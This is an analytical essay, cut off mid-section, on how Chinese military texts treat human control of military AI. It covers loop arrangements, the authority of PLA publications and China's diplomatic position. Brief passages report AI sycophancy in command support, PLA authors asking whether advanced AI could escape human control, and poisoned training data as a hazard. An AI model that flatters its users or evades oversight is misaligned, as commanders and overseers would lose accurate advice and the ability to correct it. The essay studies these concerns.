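# Chinese Military Writing on Human Control of AI, and What It Reveals About Beijing's Policy

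## Human control of military AI and how Chinese doctrine reaches print

Human control of military AI means that a person makes, approves or can stop a decision that software could otherwise carry out alone. Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, pick out targets, propose plans and steer weapons, and for each use they have to decide where a commander must step in. In China, that decision belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA.

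Chinese officials readily endorse the general principle of human control. On 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said that people must keep primacy in military uses of AI and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so his remark also contrasted China's position with Washington's.

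Military writers repeat the principle at home. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched PLA Daily, the commission's official newspaper, by keyword for articles that place the final decision, or the responsibility for it, with a human commander. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of the increase comes from the growth in writing about AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share with this message rose only from just under 5 per cent to about 6.

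Chinese texts state the principle that commanders decide much more often than they give rules for applying it. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for AI-driven war, or on how exactly AI fits into them. A usable rule would name the action that needs approval, the rank of the person who gives it, the information and time that person must have, and what the machine does when the radio link fails. The principle alone settles none of these details, so a count of how often Chinese texts state it does not measure how precisely they specify it.

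### One air-defence battery, three arrangements

Analysts usually describe human control by a person's place relative to a "loop", the cycle from spotting a target to attacking it. *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a Chinese-language statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s views on autonomous weapons, divides this cycle into selecting a target (searching for or detecting, identifying, tracking and choosing it) and attacking it (using force). The ICRC defines a weapon as autonomous if it does both without human intervention, which includes some weapons already in service.

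Suppose that the radar of an air-defence battery picks up a missile heading for an airfield. Who does what next depends on the setting.

| Arrangement | Who detects and tracks | Who selects the target | Who approves the shot | Who can abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop (人在回路中) | Radar and software | Software proposes, an operator confirms | The operator, for every shot; nothing launches otherwise | The operator, by withholding approval |
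| Human on the loop (人在环上) | Radar and software | Software | Nobody; the battery fires by itself | An operator who watches and can halt the launch |
| Human out of the loop (人在环外) | Radar and software | Software | Nobody | Nobody, for the individual shot |

The difference lies in what happens if the operator does nothing, as an example with invented figures shows. If the missile first appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second, it arrives in about 67 seconds. If the software needs 10 seconds to classify the track, and the interceptor has to leave its launcher 30 seconds before impact, the operator has 27 seconds to act. If he freezes, the airfield is lost with a human in the loop, whereas with a human on the loop the battery fires, and the track may turn out to be an airliner. When twenty missiles arrive together, the operator on the loop still has a veto but hardly any time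 to examine the tracks.

Even when a battery can fire without human approval, someone has chosen to switch it to that mode and has set the sector it covers and the hours it operates. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) proposes holding commanders responsible for these earlier choices, including the program they select and the area they mark on a map. The proposal starts from the claim that the war in Ukraine has in effect ended the requirement for a person to approve every lethal engagement. That claim is about practice in one war and does not establish what the PLA would do.

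Definitions of these labels also vary. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a guide to responsible military AI, defines "in the loop" more strictly, as human input at every stage and not only at the moment of firing. The phrase appears in neither British nor American formal doctrine, according to the guide. Lim finds that PLA Daily's contributors use the same three-step progression and describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene. An operator "on the loop" has that same authority, but does not have to approve each shot.

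According to the Indian news site DT Next, a PLA Daily article observed that even autonomous missile defence typically relies on human operators for final decisions, so that somebody is accountable. "Typically" describes usual practice and leaves open whether a battery commander may switch to automatic fire when a large salvo is incoming.

### Advice, weapon release and nuclear use

The loop vocabulary fits the release of weapons best, and two other kinds of decision need separate treatment.

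Much military AI is decision-support software that sorts information or proposes options, while a commander formally decides. Because the software never fires anything, a person is always in the loop on paper. In practice, his control depends on whether he can test the software's output, which takes staff who can rework the estimate, time to ask for alternatives, and reason to doubt the first answer. PLA writers know about this problem. The South China Morning Post describes a PLA Daily article on AI "sycophancy", a model's tendency to produce answers that match what users already believe, which could distort assessments and confirm a choice the commander had already made.

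The top political leadership decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and an error would be far more serious than with other weapons. AI can also influence that decision long before anyone gives an order, through early-warning systems and communications networks. A promise that only a person may order a launch does not limit the use of AI in these systems, even though their output could convince that person that a launch is necessary.

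A statement about one of these decisions does not apply to the others. Jiang Bin's remark in March 2026 concerned weapon systems, while the typical PLA Daily article in Lim's count concerns staff work, in which AI processes information and drafts options and the commander chooses among them. Neither specifies how long an operator must have before a battery fires.

### The party's army and intelligentized warfare

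Unlike most armies, the PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the state. Xi Jinping heads the party and chairs the Central Military Commission, and political commissars work alongside commanders down through the ranks. Human control in China therefore has two layers, the commander's control of the machine and the party's control of the commander, and a text about "control" may concern either. The commission has had seven seats since 2017, but in August 2026 Lim counted only two remaining members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Any regulation the commission issues at present comes from those two men.

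Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation (机械化) equips the force with engines, armour and firepower. Informatisation (信息化) connects it through digital networks, so that commanders can see more and strike more precisely. Intelligentisation (智能化) adds AI and autonomous systems. At the 19th party congress in 2017, as Bresnick recounts, Xi told the PLA to achieve basic mechanisation and make progress on informatisation by 2020, and to speed up intelligentisation. He also set the longer-term targets that planners still work to, a fully modernised force by 2035 and a world-class one by 2050. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government noted the growing place of "intelligence" in warfare but treated intelligentised war as still taking shape while the PLA finished the earlier stages. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, then directed the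 military to develop all three together.

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's term for the kind of war that is supposed to result. Iida (飯田, 2020) pieced the concept together from Chinese writing in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a study from Japan's defence research institute. PLA writers expect commanders and AI to make decisions jointly, each making up for the other's weaknesses. They also expect crewed and uncrewed platforms to fight as teams, and the battlefield to spread into virtual space, including the minds of enemy leaders. Uncrewed systems would do most of the fighting at the front, while people would withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. Iida reports that, in the Chinese debate, whether this amounts to a revolution depends on how far the technology advances.

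The withdrawal to the rear leaves open how much control humans keep over individual strikes. A general who sets a campaign's aims from a headquarters hundreds of kilometres away is deciding, and a PLA Daily writer could truthfully say so, even if each drone at the front picks its own targets. The concept is also compatible with keeping a human in the loop for every strike. Bresnick calls the official definitions of both informatisation and intelligentisation purposefully vague. That vagueness is convenient for an organisation that cannot yet know what its machines will be able to do.

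Even so, China's strategic community has high hopes for the third stage. Many of its members see AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, describe intelligentisation as one of Xi's top priorities.

### Which texts carry authority

Foreign analysts rely heavily on Chinese texts because they have little other evidence. The PLA has fought no major campaign since its invasion of Vietnam in 1979, so *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, argues that the PLA's written concepts are the best available indication of how it would fight. The texts differ greatly in their institutional backing. Burke and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which party leaders supply the guiding theory, the Central Military Commission turns it into strategic guidelines, and the commission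 and the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institution, develop operational concepts and doctrine.

Speeches by the top leader and government white papers rank highest. The party leadership backs the speeches, and the information office of the State Council, China's cabinet, publishes the white papers. PLA officers also study Xi's collected military thought, whose fourth volume appeared in 2025 and contains benchmarks for the goals the PLA must meet by 2027, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 8* (2025). Texts of this rank can commit the PLA to aims, dates and spending priorities, but they are too general to commit an operator to anything. Remarks by ministry spokesmen, such as Jiang Bin's, present an authorised position abroad in the government's name, but they are short and usually respond to that week's news.

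Operational regulations are the texts that soldiers must obey. *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (Finkelstein, 2021) explains that the PLA has no single word for doctrine and that the closest term is 作战条令, "operations regulations". The commission issues them, but rarely. In June 1999 it issued a large set for the campaign and tactical levels, which Rising Powers Initiative describes as a major step in doctrinal reform. The PLA developed a successor generation in the following decade but never formally issued it, according to Burke and colleagues. The Diplomat's *When Will the PLA Finally Update Its Doctrine?* (2017) treated the delay as a bottleneck for joint operations and training. Officers looking for rules on AI in those years would have been consulting the 1999 regulations.

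In November 2020, with Xi's approval, the commission issued a new rulebook, the Guidelines on Joint Operations of the Chinese People's Liberation Army (Trial). Some translators call it an "outline" because the Chinese word, 纲要, can mean either. The commission has kept the text secret, so Finkelstein worked from 37 Chinese articles about it, many in nearly identical official wording, and a few interviews with officers and experts. From these he established that the Guidelines sit at the top of a new system of regulations and that joint operations are now the basic form of combat at any scale. The Guidelines also cover command relations among the commission, the regional theatre commands and the services. An officer of the commission's Joint Staff Department said on television that the document is binding on lower-level regulations. Global Times' *Joint PLA combat exercises to be normalized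 amid intensifying situation* adds that the commission ordered every level of the armed forces to treat it as the fundamental basis for joint combat and training.

AI is a minor part of the public account of the Guidelines. PLA Daily's *China's guidelines on joint operations aim for future warfare* (2020) reports that Ren Guoqiang, then the defence ministry's spokesman, listed the spread of precise, "intelligent", stealthy and unmanned weapons among the changes behind the document. A general at the Academy of Military Science linked the Guidelines to faster development of intelligent warfare. The official summaries that Finkelstein quotes list command, combat operations, support, mobilisation and political work as topics, but not the approval of machine decisions. He expects the theatre commands and services to write more specific regulations under the Guidelines. If the PLA has a rule on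 when an air-defence crew may switch to automatic fire, it is most likely in those regulations, which outsiders are unlikely to see.

Textbooks rank below the regulations, and the most important is the *Science of Military Strategy*. Two institutions use this title, which causes confusion. The Academy of Military Science published the 2013 edition, and the PLA's National Defense University published the 2020 edition. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* describes the academy's version as a heavily vetted consensus document that dozens of senior authors worked on for years. A text's authority is usually judged by how it was produced. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, recommends a method developed by the American research centre CNA. According to that method, authoritative books tend to have principal editors and an editorial committee rather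 than a single named author, and the editors will have cleared the text with the relevant PLA departments. Such a textbook shows what the institution teaches its officers, but its contents are not orders.

Analysts sometimes forget the distinction. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025) treats the 2020 edition as a doctrinal turn that "codifies" AI and autonomy in Chinese strategy. Yet a university published the 2020 edition, and four years later Bresnick still found no official guidance on intelligentized warfare. Mattis also points out that PLA publications often fail to separate existing doctrine and capabilities from those the military would like to have. A chapter on how commanders and AI share decisions may therefore be a forecast, even if it is written like a manual.

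Professional journals carry debates that textbooks and regulations later draw on. The most prominent is *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Science. Its editors decide what appears, and authors write under their own names, so an article does not commit the PLA to anything, but it does show which ideas an officer may discuss in public. Of the 59 articles on obstacles to military AI in Bresnick's sample, 20 came from people at the PLA or its academies, 16 from the defence industry, 12 from universities outside the PLA, and the rest from various or unidentified authors. More than three-quarters of the articles appeared in outlets run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. Bresnick cautions that even PLA authors may not know about the latest systems, or may lack permission to write about them, and that self-censorship may shape what the others say.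 He does not claim that any of these authors influences policy.

The authority of PLA Daily's theory articles is harder to judge. The newspaper's publisher is at the top of the military, but the articles are short, individual officers and researchers sign many of them, and most propose or explain ideas. Editors check them against party and military positions, according to *PLA Daily Translation*, an English version of a 2025 article on artificial general intelligence. That article ran in the paper's Military Forum section, in a column on intelligentized warfare that had passed 70 instalments by April 2023. The paper's readers are mainly serving soldiers and armed police. Lim argues that the paper prints nothing without institutional authorisation, and that a position its editors have printed for years without revising is evidence of institutional commitment, whatever individual officers may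 believe.

One signed essay commits the PLA to very little, but 150 in a year that all agree show at least what the leadership wants its soldiers to read. Repetition does not add detail, however. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an American outlet on security policy, complains that PLA Daily and similar publications are either too vague about the wartime use of new technology or too full of political jargon to help a military planner, and that analysts therefore rely on outdated doctrinal texts.

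Civilian scholarship has the least authority. Chinese professors of law, international relations and engineering write about military AI with the approval of their universities and journal editors, but their work doesn't commit the military to anything. Bresnick observes that authors without ties to the PLA probably also know less about sensitive systems. A law professor's article on who should authorise a strike is good evidence of what Chinese academics think and are free to publish, but we can infer little from it about an air-defence crew's orders.

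## What Chinese military texts say about who decides

The most detailed public answer appeared in PLA Daily on 18 April 2019, in an article by Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Science on how far AI command systems should decide by themselves. Its title begins "Also Discuss", which suggests that they were joining an existing debate. Iida summarises their proposal in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, the updated English version of his 2020 study. They divide command into tactics, campaigns and strategy, and give AI less authority at each higher level.

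At the tactical level, AI would take the central role. Command at this level includes choosing targets and authorising attacks, and Yuan and colleagues observe that the transfer of this authority to AI is already speeding up. They recommend giving the command system this authority in air, missile and network defence, where people could lose the engagement by reacting too slowly. They say a person should still command directly in cases that are politically very sensitive, have a special objective or unfold in a complex environment. At the campaign level, AI could take over part of planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets and allocating resources. At the strategic level, AI would only assist. People would keep control of personnel, of when fighting starts and ends, and of weapons that can cause mass casualties. Yuan and colleagues want people to keep the final decision at this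 level even if the technology improves rapidly.

Under this proposal, the air-defence battery in the earlier example would fire without waiting for its operator. Iida's summary leaves open whether the operator could still stop a shot, so the human could be on the loop or out of the loop, but not in the loop. The exceptions could apply often, since an airfield near civilian air routes is a complex environment by any ordinary meaning, and almost any shot over the Taiwan Strait would be politically sensitive. Depending on how broadly a commander reads them, he could keep the decision to fire in nearly every engagement or only rarely.

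The article therefore contains both a firm statement that people must keep the final decision and a recommendation that machines decide when to fire. These are consistent because they concern different levels of command. A count of such statements in PLA Daily, such as Lim's, does not show which level each one concerns.

### Human-machine collaborative decision-making

Yuan and colleagues were writing during a wider debate about how commanders and AI should make decisions together. In the Japanese original of his study, Iida (飯田) calls this 人機協同決策, or human-machine collaborative decision-making (人机协同决策 in Chinese). The PLA authors he read largely agree that people are creative and flexible, while machines are fast and precise and do not tire, but they disagree about what this means for who should have authority.

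In China National Defense Daily on 13 February 2019, Dong Jianmin argues that the vertical chain of command, from headquarters down to units in the field, will no longer work because the human brain cannot take in a battle that changes from one moment to the next. He says commanders therefore need a support system that prompts them, unasked, to make decisions based on its latest analysis. Officers would still make the decisions, but the software would determine when they have to decide and what information they see.

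In PLA Daily on 21 January 2020, Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen described current command systems as external tools that collect and pass on information. A future "command brain" (指挥大脑), they wrote, would merge with the commander's thinking and act as an extension of it. If that happened, it would be hard to tell afterwards which part of an order came from the officer.

Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University expects the process to go further. In PLA Daily on 15 January 2019, he described three forms of "intelligentized" decision. In the first, people make the high-level decisions that call for artistry, and machines process the data. In the second, a "cloud brain" links scattered units and sits at the centre of command and control. In the third, which he makes conditional on advances in neural networks, AI makes strategic decisions with no human involvement. Li is predicting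 this rather than recommending it, but three months later, in the same newspaper, Yuan and colleagues reserved decisions at that level for people.

Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces took the opposite view on 30 April 2019, also in PLA Daily. He argued that machines are products of human wisdom and cannot surpass human creativity or flexibility, so people will remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare".

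Iida sees a firmly entrenched view that people should have the final say at high levels, but no consensus on how to divide roles between people and machines. Some authors wrote of joint decision-making (人机共同决策), others of mixed decisions (人机混合决定) or joint decisions (人机共同决定). Iida expects one term to prevail only once the PLA agrees on the arrangement. The varied wording suggests that the officers were probably not working from an approved rule.

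The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* comes from the same period and carries more institutional weight than any of these articles. China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, a translation series from the US Air Force's university, calls it a capstone document on China's current military strategy. Mayer reads the textbook as a plan to gain a decision-making advantage through machine intelligence and human-machine collaboration. In his account, it acknowledges that commanders need flexibility but presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, not as a reason to delegate autonomy. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from an American defence think tank, similarly reports that Chinese strategists expect AI to turn sensor data into sets of targets for operational commanders.

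Mayer's reading needs some caution. For the point about centralisation, he cites the American scholar Taylor Fravel rather than the textbook itself. The institute also used an automatic translation engine to produce its English version of the textbook, so it is unsafe to base an argument on the exact wording of a sentence about authority. Even if Mayer is right, centralisation affects only which human is supposed to decide. For example, a theatre commander with better software may take decisions that once belonged to a brigade.

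### Speed, and the step from approving to supervising

The usual argument for giving machines more authority is speed. A contributor to PLA Daily (18 May 2021) traced the combat decision cycle, from observing the enemy to acting, through five wars. It took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones that both search and strike made it almost instantaneous. The contributor writes that decisions based only on a commander's experience already look dull and slow.

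The contributor gives no source for these figures, and the last one is weaker support for the argument than it seems. A drone that carries both a camera and a missile removes the delay between finding a target and hitting it, but its remote pilot can still approve the shot, so the speed of the cycle only partly determines the human's role.

The word "loop" needs similar care. On 11 February 2020 a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) wrote that informatised war has people in the loop (人在回路中), whereas intelligentised war has data in the loop (数据在回路中). The passage is about intelligence work such as cleaning data, searching for information and recognising patterns, although the sentence on its own seems to remove people from the decision to fire. The contributor wants machines to lead this work and people to assist. "People in the loop" here means that the work depends on human brainpower, not that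 a person approves anything. An analyst who searches Chinese texts for the phrase will therefore find some statements about reliance on human brainpower and others about human approval.

"Human-on-the-Loop: The Development Trend of Intelligentized Command Systems", an article in PLA Daily, argues that technology will push armed forces towards human-on-the-loop command of autonomous weapons, in which commanders mostly watch. It treats human-in-the-loop command, in which people approve each action, as an intermediate stage. Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter (2022) summarised the article in April of that year in *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, a newsletter from the research centre CNA. The article is a prediction about armed forces in general and does not announce a PLA policy, but PLA Daily printed it even though the newspaper often prints the principle that commanders decide.

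Kerrigan and colleagues summarise a companion piece from PLA Daily by a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy. "Pay Attention to the Role of Humans in Unmanned Operations" argues that people remain integral to unmanned operations because they develop the technology, plan the operation and help carry it out. This considerably widens the idea of human control, since an engineer who sets a drone's recognition threshold two years before a war has a part in the outcome, as does the planner who draws its patrol area. But if their contributions are enough, a drone that nobody can stop in flight would also count as under human control.

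Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong, of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, describe a more concrete situation in PLA Daily on 20 April 2023. They consider a formation of crewed and uncrewed platforms whose commander sits in one of the crewed ones. He has to operate his own platform while adjusting the plan, assigning tasks to the drones and correcting their mistakes. They warn that if he does all this by hand, the workload may break up the formation and cause the mission to fail.

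They would therefore give an onboard system the repetitive calculations that must be done quickly. It would process information, assess threats, generate a plan and revise it as the situation changes. It would also turn the commander's intention into instructions for each drone and send them. The commander would concentrate on high-level decisions and on confirming key events (关键事件确认). As a model, they mention a foreign system that lets an airborne mission commander manage several drones at once and prompts him to confirm at critical decision points.

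This arrangement puts a human in the loop for some actions and on the loop for the rest. However, Zhao and Lü do not define a key event. Weapon release would be an obvious candidate, but a formation under attack might release weapons dozens of times in a few minutes, and their central argument is that the commander cannot attend to everything. They also think today's drones have too little autonomy, and that a formation whose drones depend entirely on its crewed platforms will not keep up with a fast battle.

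Zhao and Lü also discuss which human controls a drone, a question other authors tend to ignore. They distinguish three grades of cooperation. At the lowest, a crewed unit receives a drone's sensor data directly. At the next, it also controls the drone's payload, and at the highest, it controls the drone's movements as well. They advise against always choosing the highest grade. When a long-range reconnaissance drone supports ground-based missiles or artillery, the firing unit needs only the drone's data. A control station in the rear should keep flying the drone, because flying it would distract the firing unit from its own task. Two crews in different places then control parts of the same strike, and neither oversees all of it.

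### Reasons for keeping the commander

Authors who insist on the commander's authority rely partly on the limits of present-day AI and partly on reasons that would hold for any machine. If AI overcomes those limits, only the second set of reasons will still support their conclusion.

The PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024 argues against replacing human decision-making with AI on grounds of both capability and responsibility. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* carries the South China Morning Post's account of it. The article argues that AI works within the boundaries of its algorithms, often lacks originality and has no self-awareness, while a commander can respond to the unexpected and exploit an enemy's weakness. These are claims about capability, and better software could overturn them. Li Minghai had already suggested in 2019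 that AI might one day deepen its self-awareness, which he saw as the route to decisions without people. The 2024 article adds that AI cannot reflect on its own actions or take responsibility for them. A more capable system would not remove that objection, because responsibility in an army means that a superior or a court can hold somebody to account.

The article also describes two arrangements as if they were one. In the first, "humans plan and AI executes". In the second, machines analyse data and suggest actions, and "final decisions rest with human commanders" as a safeguard against black-box errors that nobody can trace. A commander decides something under both arrangements, but only the second leaves the last step to him. For example, a swarm that receives an approved plan and then finds and strikes its own targets follows the first arrangement, while a headquarters where AI proposes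 a plan and a general approves it follows the second.

Zhang Long gives a political reason for keeping people at the centre. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024; the year is that of the US Naval War College's English version) appeared in People's Navy, the Chinese navy's official newspaper, in a series meant to explain intelligent warfare to sailors after the party congress of October 2022. Zhang rejects both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do everything. He argues that AI can change the form of war but not its essence, which is politics, and that officers, soldiers and the masses still determine the outcome.

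This is standard party theory, and it sets no limit on delegation. A few lines earlier Zhang predicts that weapon systems with a weak centre, or none, will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". He sees no contradiction, because the people who decide a war's outcome need not be those who control each weapon. Another article in the series, on the advantages of unmanned forces, goes further. According to Christopher Sharman, who directs the institute that translated both articles, it argues that these forces are more flexible because they eliminate the need for command and control.

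On 7 May 2020 another author, writing in PLA Daily (2020), listed an "autonomy risk" (自主性风险) among the dangers of military AI. As AI spreads from tactics to strategy, the author warns, human supervision may weaken greatly or even disappear. On a fully automated battlefield, AI would pick out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and work out within moments how to strike them. The enemy would have less time to react, both sides would be more tempted to strike first, and a machine's mistaken strategic decision could be catastrophic. The author argues that armies may go ahead regardless because no great power dares to fall behind. Each therefore adopts systems it knows to be unreliable, which the author calls a prisoner's dilemma (a situation in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off). The article includes no rule that would keep a human supervisor in place.

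*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu 2025), printed in PLA Daily on 21 January 2025, presents the same dilemma more sharply. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Rong and Hu both work at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, and Hu Xiaofeng, who has held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They ask whether an army could give AGI the authority to fire intelligent weapons. They write that refusing would make the weapons a far weaker deterrent, while agreeing would put human life and death in the hands of machines that have no stake in them. They say the choice between keeping people in the loop with full oversight and giving the weapons complete autonomy needs deep thought.

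Rong and Hu do not answer the question about firing authority. Later in the article they insist that AI must remain under human control because people may misuse it in moments of passion, and that it cannot escape human oversight because the people who train it pass on their biases. They think an army cannot outsource all its ethical and political questions to a machine. But they also cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who knows of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent, and they wonder whether control will be possible. Mayer claims that the PLA frames AGI as an extension of intelligentization and not as an ethical dilemma, but Rong and Hu, who are at the university that produced the textbook he is discussing, do treat it as an ethical dilemma.

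### The articles of 2026

Two publications from the summer of 2026 deal with software that armed forces can already buy or build, and they pull in different directions.

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily printed an article on AI sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the article attributes this habit to how models are trained and to feedback from their users. Human approval gives little protection against sycophancy, because the person who approves the output is the source of the error.

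The remedies listed in AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento* are more concrete than anything in the earlier texts. Before deployment, military models should undergo "anti-sycophancy" training and tests of whether they stick to the facts under pressure. Systems that support command decisions or intelligence assessments should have to present their main assumptions, the evidence against them, alternative scenarios, a risk assessment and evidence that staff can verify. Checks by several models, wargames against an opponent and human supervision should become standard procedure. Sputnik's Arabic service, relaying the South China Morning Post, adds that the final decision must stay with a human.

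A staff officer could turn much of this into a checklist. For example, he could refuse to forward a system's recommendation to move two brigades north until it came with the strongest evidence for leaving them where they are. But these are a newspaper contributor's proposals, and they apply to advice. An operator with half a minute to launch an interceptor would not have time to read alternative scenarios.

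In August 2026, Major General Zhu, the head of the PLA's engineering university, argued for more automation in an article in *China Military Science*, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Bloomberg report. He wants the PLA to collect vast amounts of battlefield data, show the situation in real time, use algorithms to work out the best plans, and use AI to automate decisions in real time. Writing in the same journal, scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology make a milder proposal to strengthen joint decision-making by people and machines, and to use algorithms and big data to help commanders process information and draw up their own plans.

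The significance of Zhu's statement depends on what Zhu means by a decision. Software can choose a radio frequency or a drone's flight path without much controversy, but choosing whom to attack is a different kind of decision. The report does not distinguish between the two. It also reached InternetUA through another Ukrainian outlet, so its exact wording should be treated with caution. Similar confidence in the technology led Takagi (2025), a Japanese officer, to title his paper *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*

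### The texts side by side

| Text | The machine's part | The person's part | Reason given | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun, Academy of Military Science; PLA Daily, 18 April 2019 | Target choice and permission to fire in air, missile and network defence; part of campaign planning | Direct command in sensitive or complex cases; final say on strategy | Human reactions are too slow for tactical defence | Summary by Iida |
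| *Science of Military Strategy*, National Defense University, 2020 | Support for faster central decisions | Senior commanders decide | Advantage in decision-making | Reading by Mayer |
| "Human-on-the-Loop"; PLA Daily, reported April 2022 | Operation of autonomous weapons | Supervision | Technology is moving that way | Summary by Kerrigan and colleagues |
| "Pay Attention to the Role of Humans in Unmanned Operations", researcher at the Naval Research Academy; PLA Daily, reported April 2022 | Unmanned operations | Development, planning and a part in execution | People remain integral at every stage | Summary by Kerrigan and colleagues |
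| Zhang Long; People's Navy, between October 2022 and April 2024 | A growing share of combat and control | Officers, soldiers and the masses determine the outcome | AI cannot change the political essence of war | Translated extract, Zhang |
| Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong, National Defense University; PLA Daily, 20 April 2023 | Fast, repetitive work; plans and instructions to drones | High-level decisions; confirmation of key events | The commander's workload | Chinese original, PLA Daily |
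| Article on why AI cannot replace commanders; PLA Daily, 31 December 2024 | Analysis and suggestions; also "execution" | Planning and final decisions | Creativity, accountability, black-box errors | Press report in The Star |
| Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, National Defense University; PLA Daily, 21 January 2025 | Firing authority left as an open question | General control and oversight | Deterrence against the ethics of life and death | Full translation, Rong and Hu |
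| Article on AI sycophancy; PLA Daily, 9 June 2026 | Advice, with counter-evidence and alternatives | Supervision and final decision | Flattering models confirm mistakes | Press reports by Liu and AGC Communication News |
| Major General Zhu, head of the PLA's engineering university; *China Military Science*, reported August 2026 | Best plans; automated decisions in real time | Works with machines; authority not defined | Faster decisions than the enemy's | Relayed press report, InternetUA |
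| Scholars from two PLA universities; *China Military Science*, reported August 2026 | Processing of information; help with plans | Commanders draw up the plans | Better joint decisions | Relayed press report, InternetUA |

Every text in the table gives people some role, ranging from approving an action to having designed the machine years earlier. Texts on strategy or staff work place people closest to the decision, while those on missile defence or unmanned combat place them further away.

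### What the texts leave unspecified

These articles do not specify when an air-defence operator may let a battery fire by itself. Newspaper essays in any country seldom give such rules, and a foreign summary may omit details from the original. The omission is most certain in the articles by Zhao and Lü and by Rong and Hu, because their full texts are available.

The first omission is a threshold for approval. Zhao and Lü want the commander to confirm key events, and Yuan and colleagues want people to take over in politically sensitive or complex cases, but neither scheme says how to recognise such an event or case, or what rank must decide. If a track might be a foreign airliner, the schemes don't specify whether the lieutenant at the console may decide alone or must refer it to brigade or theatre command. Somebody also has to invoke the exception, and if the software sorts the cases, it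 determines when a human is asked.

The texts also omit time limits, although lack of time is the main argument for delegation. No author proposes how long an operator must have the relevant information before his approval counts, or when authority should pass to the machine because too little time remains. An operator facing the salvo of twenty missiles could approve every shot without examining it and still satisfy the principle that people decide, and an inspector would find no standard in the texts on which to base an objection.

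Any serious opponent would also try to cut communications. Li Minghai comes closest to addressing this when he writes that a cloud-brain network could reconfigure itself after a cyberattack and keep its ability to decide. His point is about the network's survival, and it leaves open whether a drone that has lost contact should fly home, circle until the link returns, continue to a target that a person has already approved, or look for a new one. Another article that Iida cites, from PLA Daily of 16 July 2019, defines swarm operations as ones in which platforms organise themselves under the control of the swarm's algorithms. The definition gives no role to a person, with or without a radio link.

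The June 2026 article goes furthest on testing, calling for trials under pressure before deployment. It sets no pass mark, names no body to run the trials and does not require new ones when developers update the model. The proposal also covers models that give advice. For weapons, the May 2020 text describes two hazards a test would have to include: enemies who feed a system poisoned data, and several AI systems that make one another less stable as they interact. None of the texts turns these hazards into a standard for accepting or rejecting a weapon.

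The texts do not say who is responsible for errors, and this gap is the hardest to reconcile with their own arguments. The December 2024 article calls for human commanders because machines cannot answer for what they do, which implies that a particular person will. Suppose the battery shoots down an airliner while in automatic mode. The operator did not approve the shot, his commander switched on the mode under a general instruction, a planner drew the sector too wide, and an engineer trained the classifier on too few civilian tracks. The naval researcher's article would count all four as part of human involvement, but none of the texts assigns blame to any of them.

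## What China has told other governments

PLA writers leave open when a person must approve a machine's action. Chinese diplomats have had to be more exact about at least one point, the definition of the weapon, because states must agree on what they are banning before they can ban it. States discuss this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2017, a group of governmental experts has met under the treaty to consider lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action. Every decision needs consensus, so any party, including China, can block one.

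### The five-part test

In April 2018 China gave the experts a position paper listing five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it works without human control, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves beyond human expectations. On a strict reading, a weapon that lacked any one of these was not a lethal autonomous weapon, so the experts had no reason to discuss it. That same month, Chinese delegates called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

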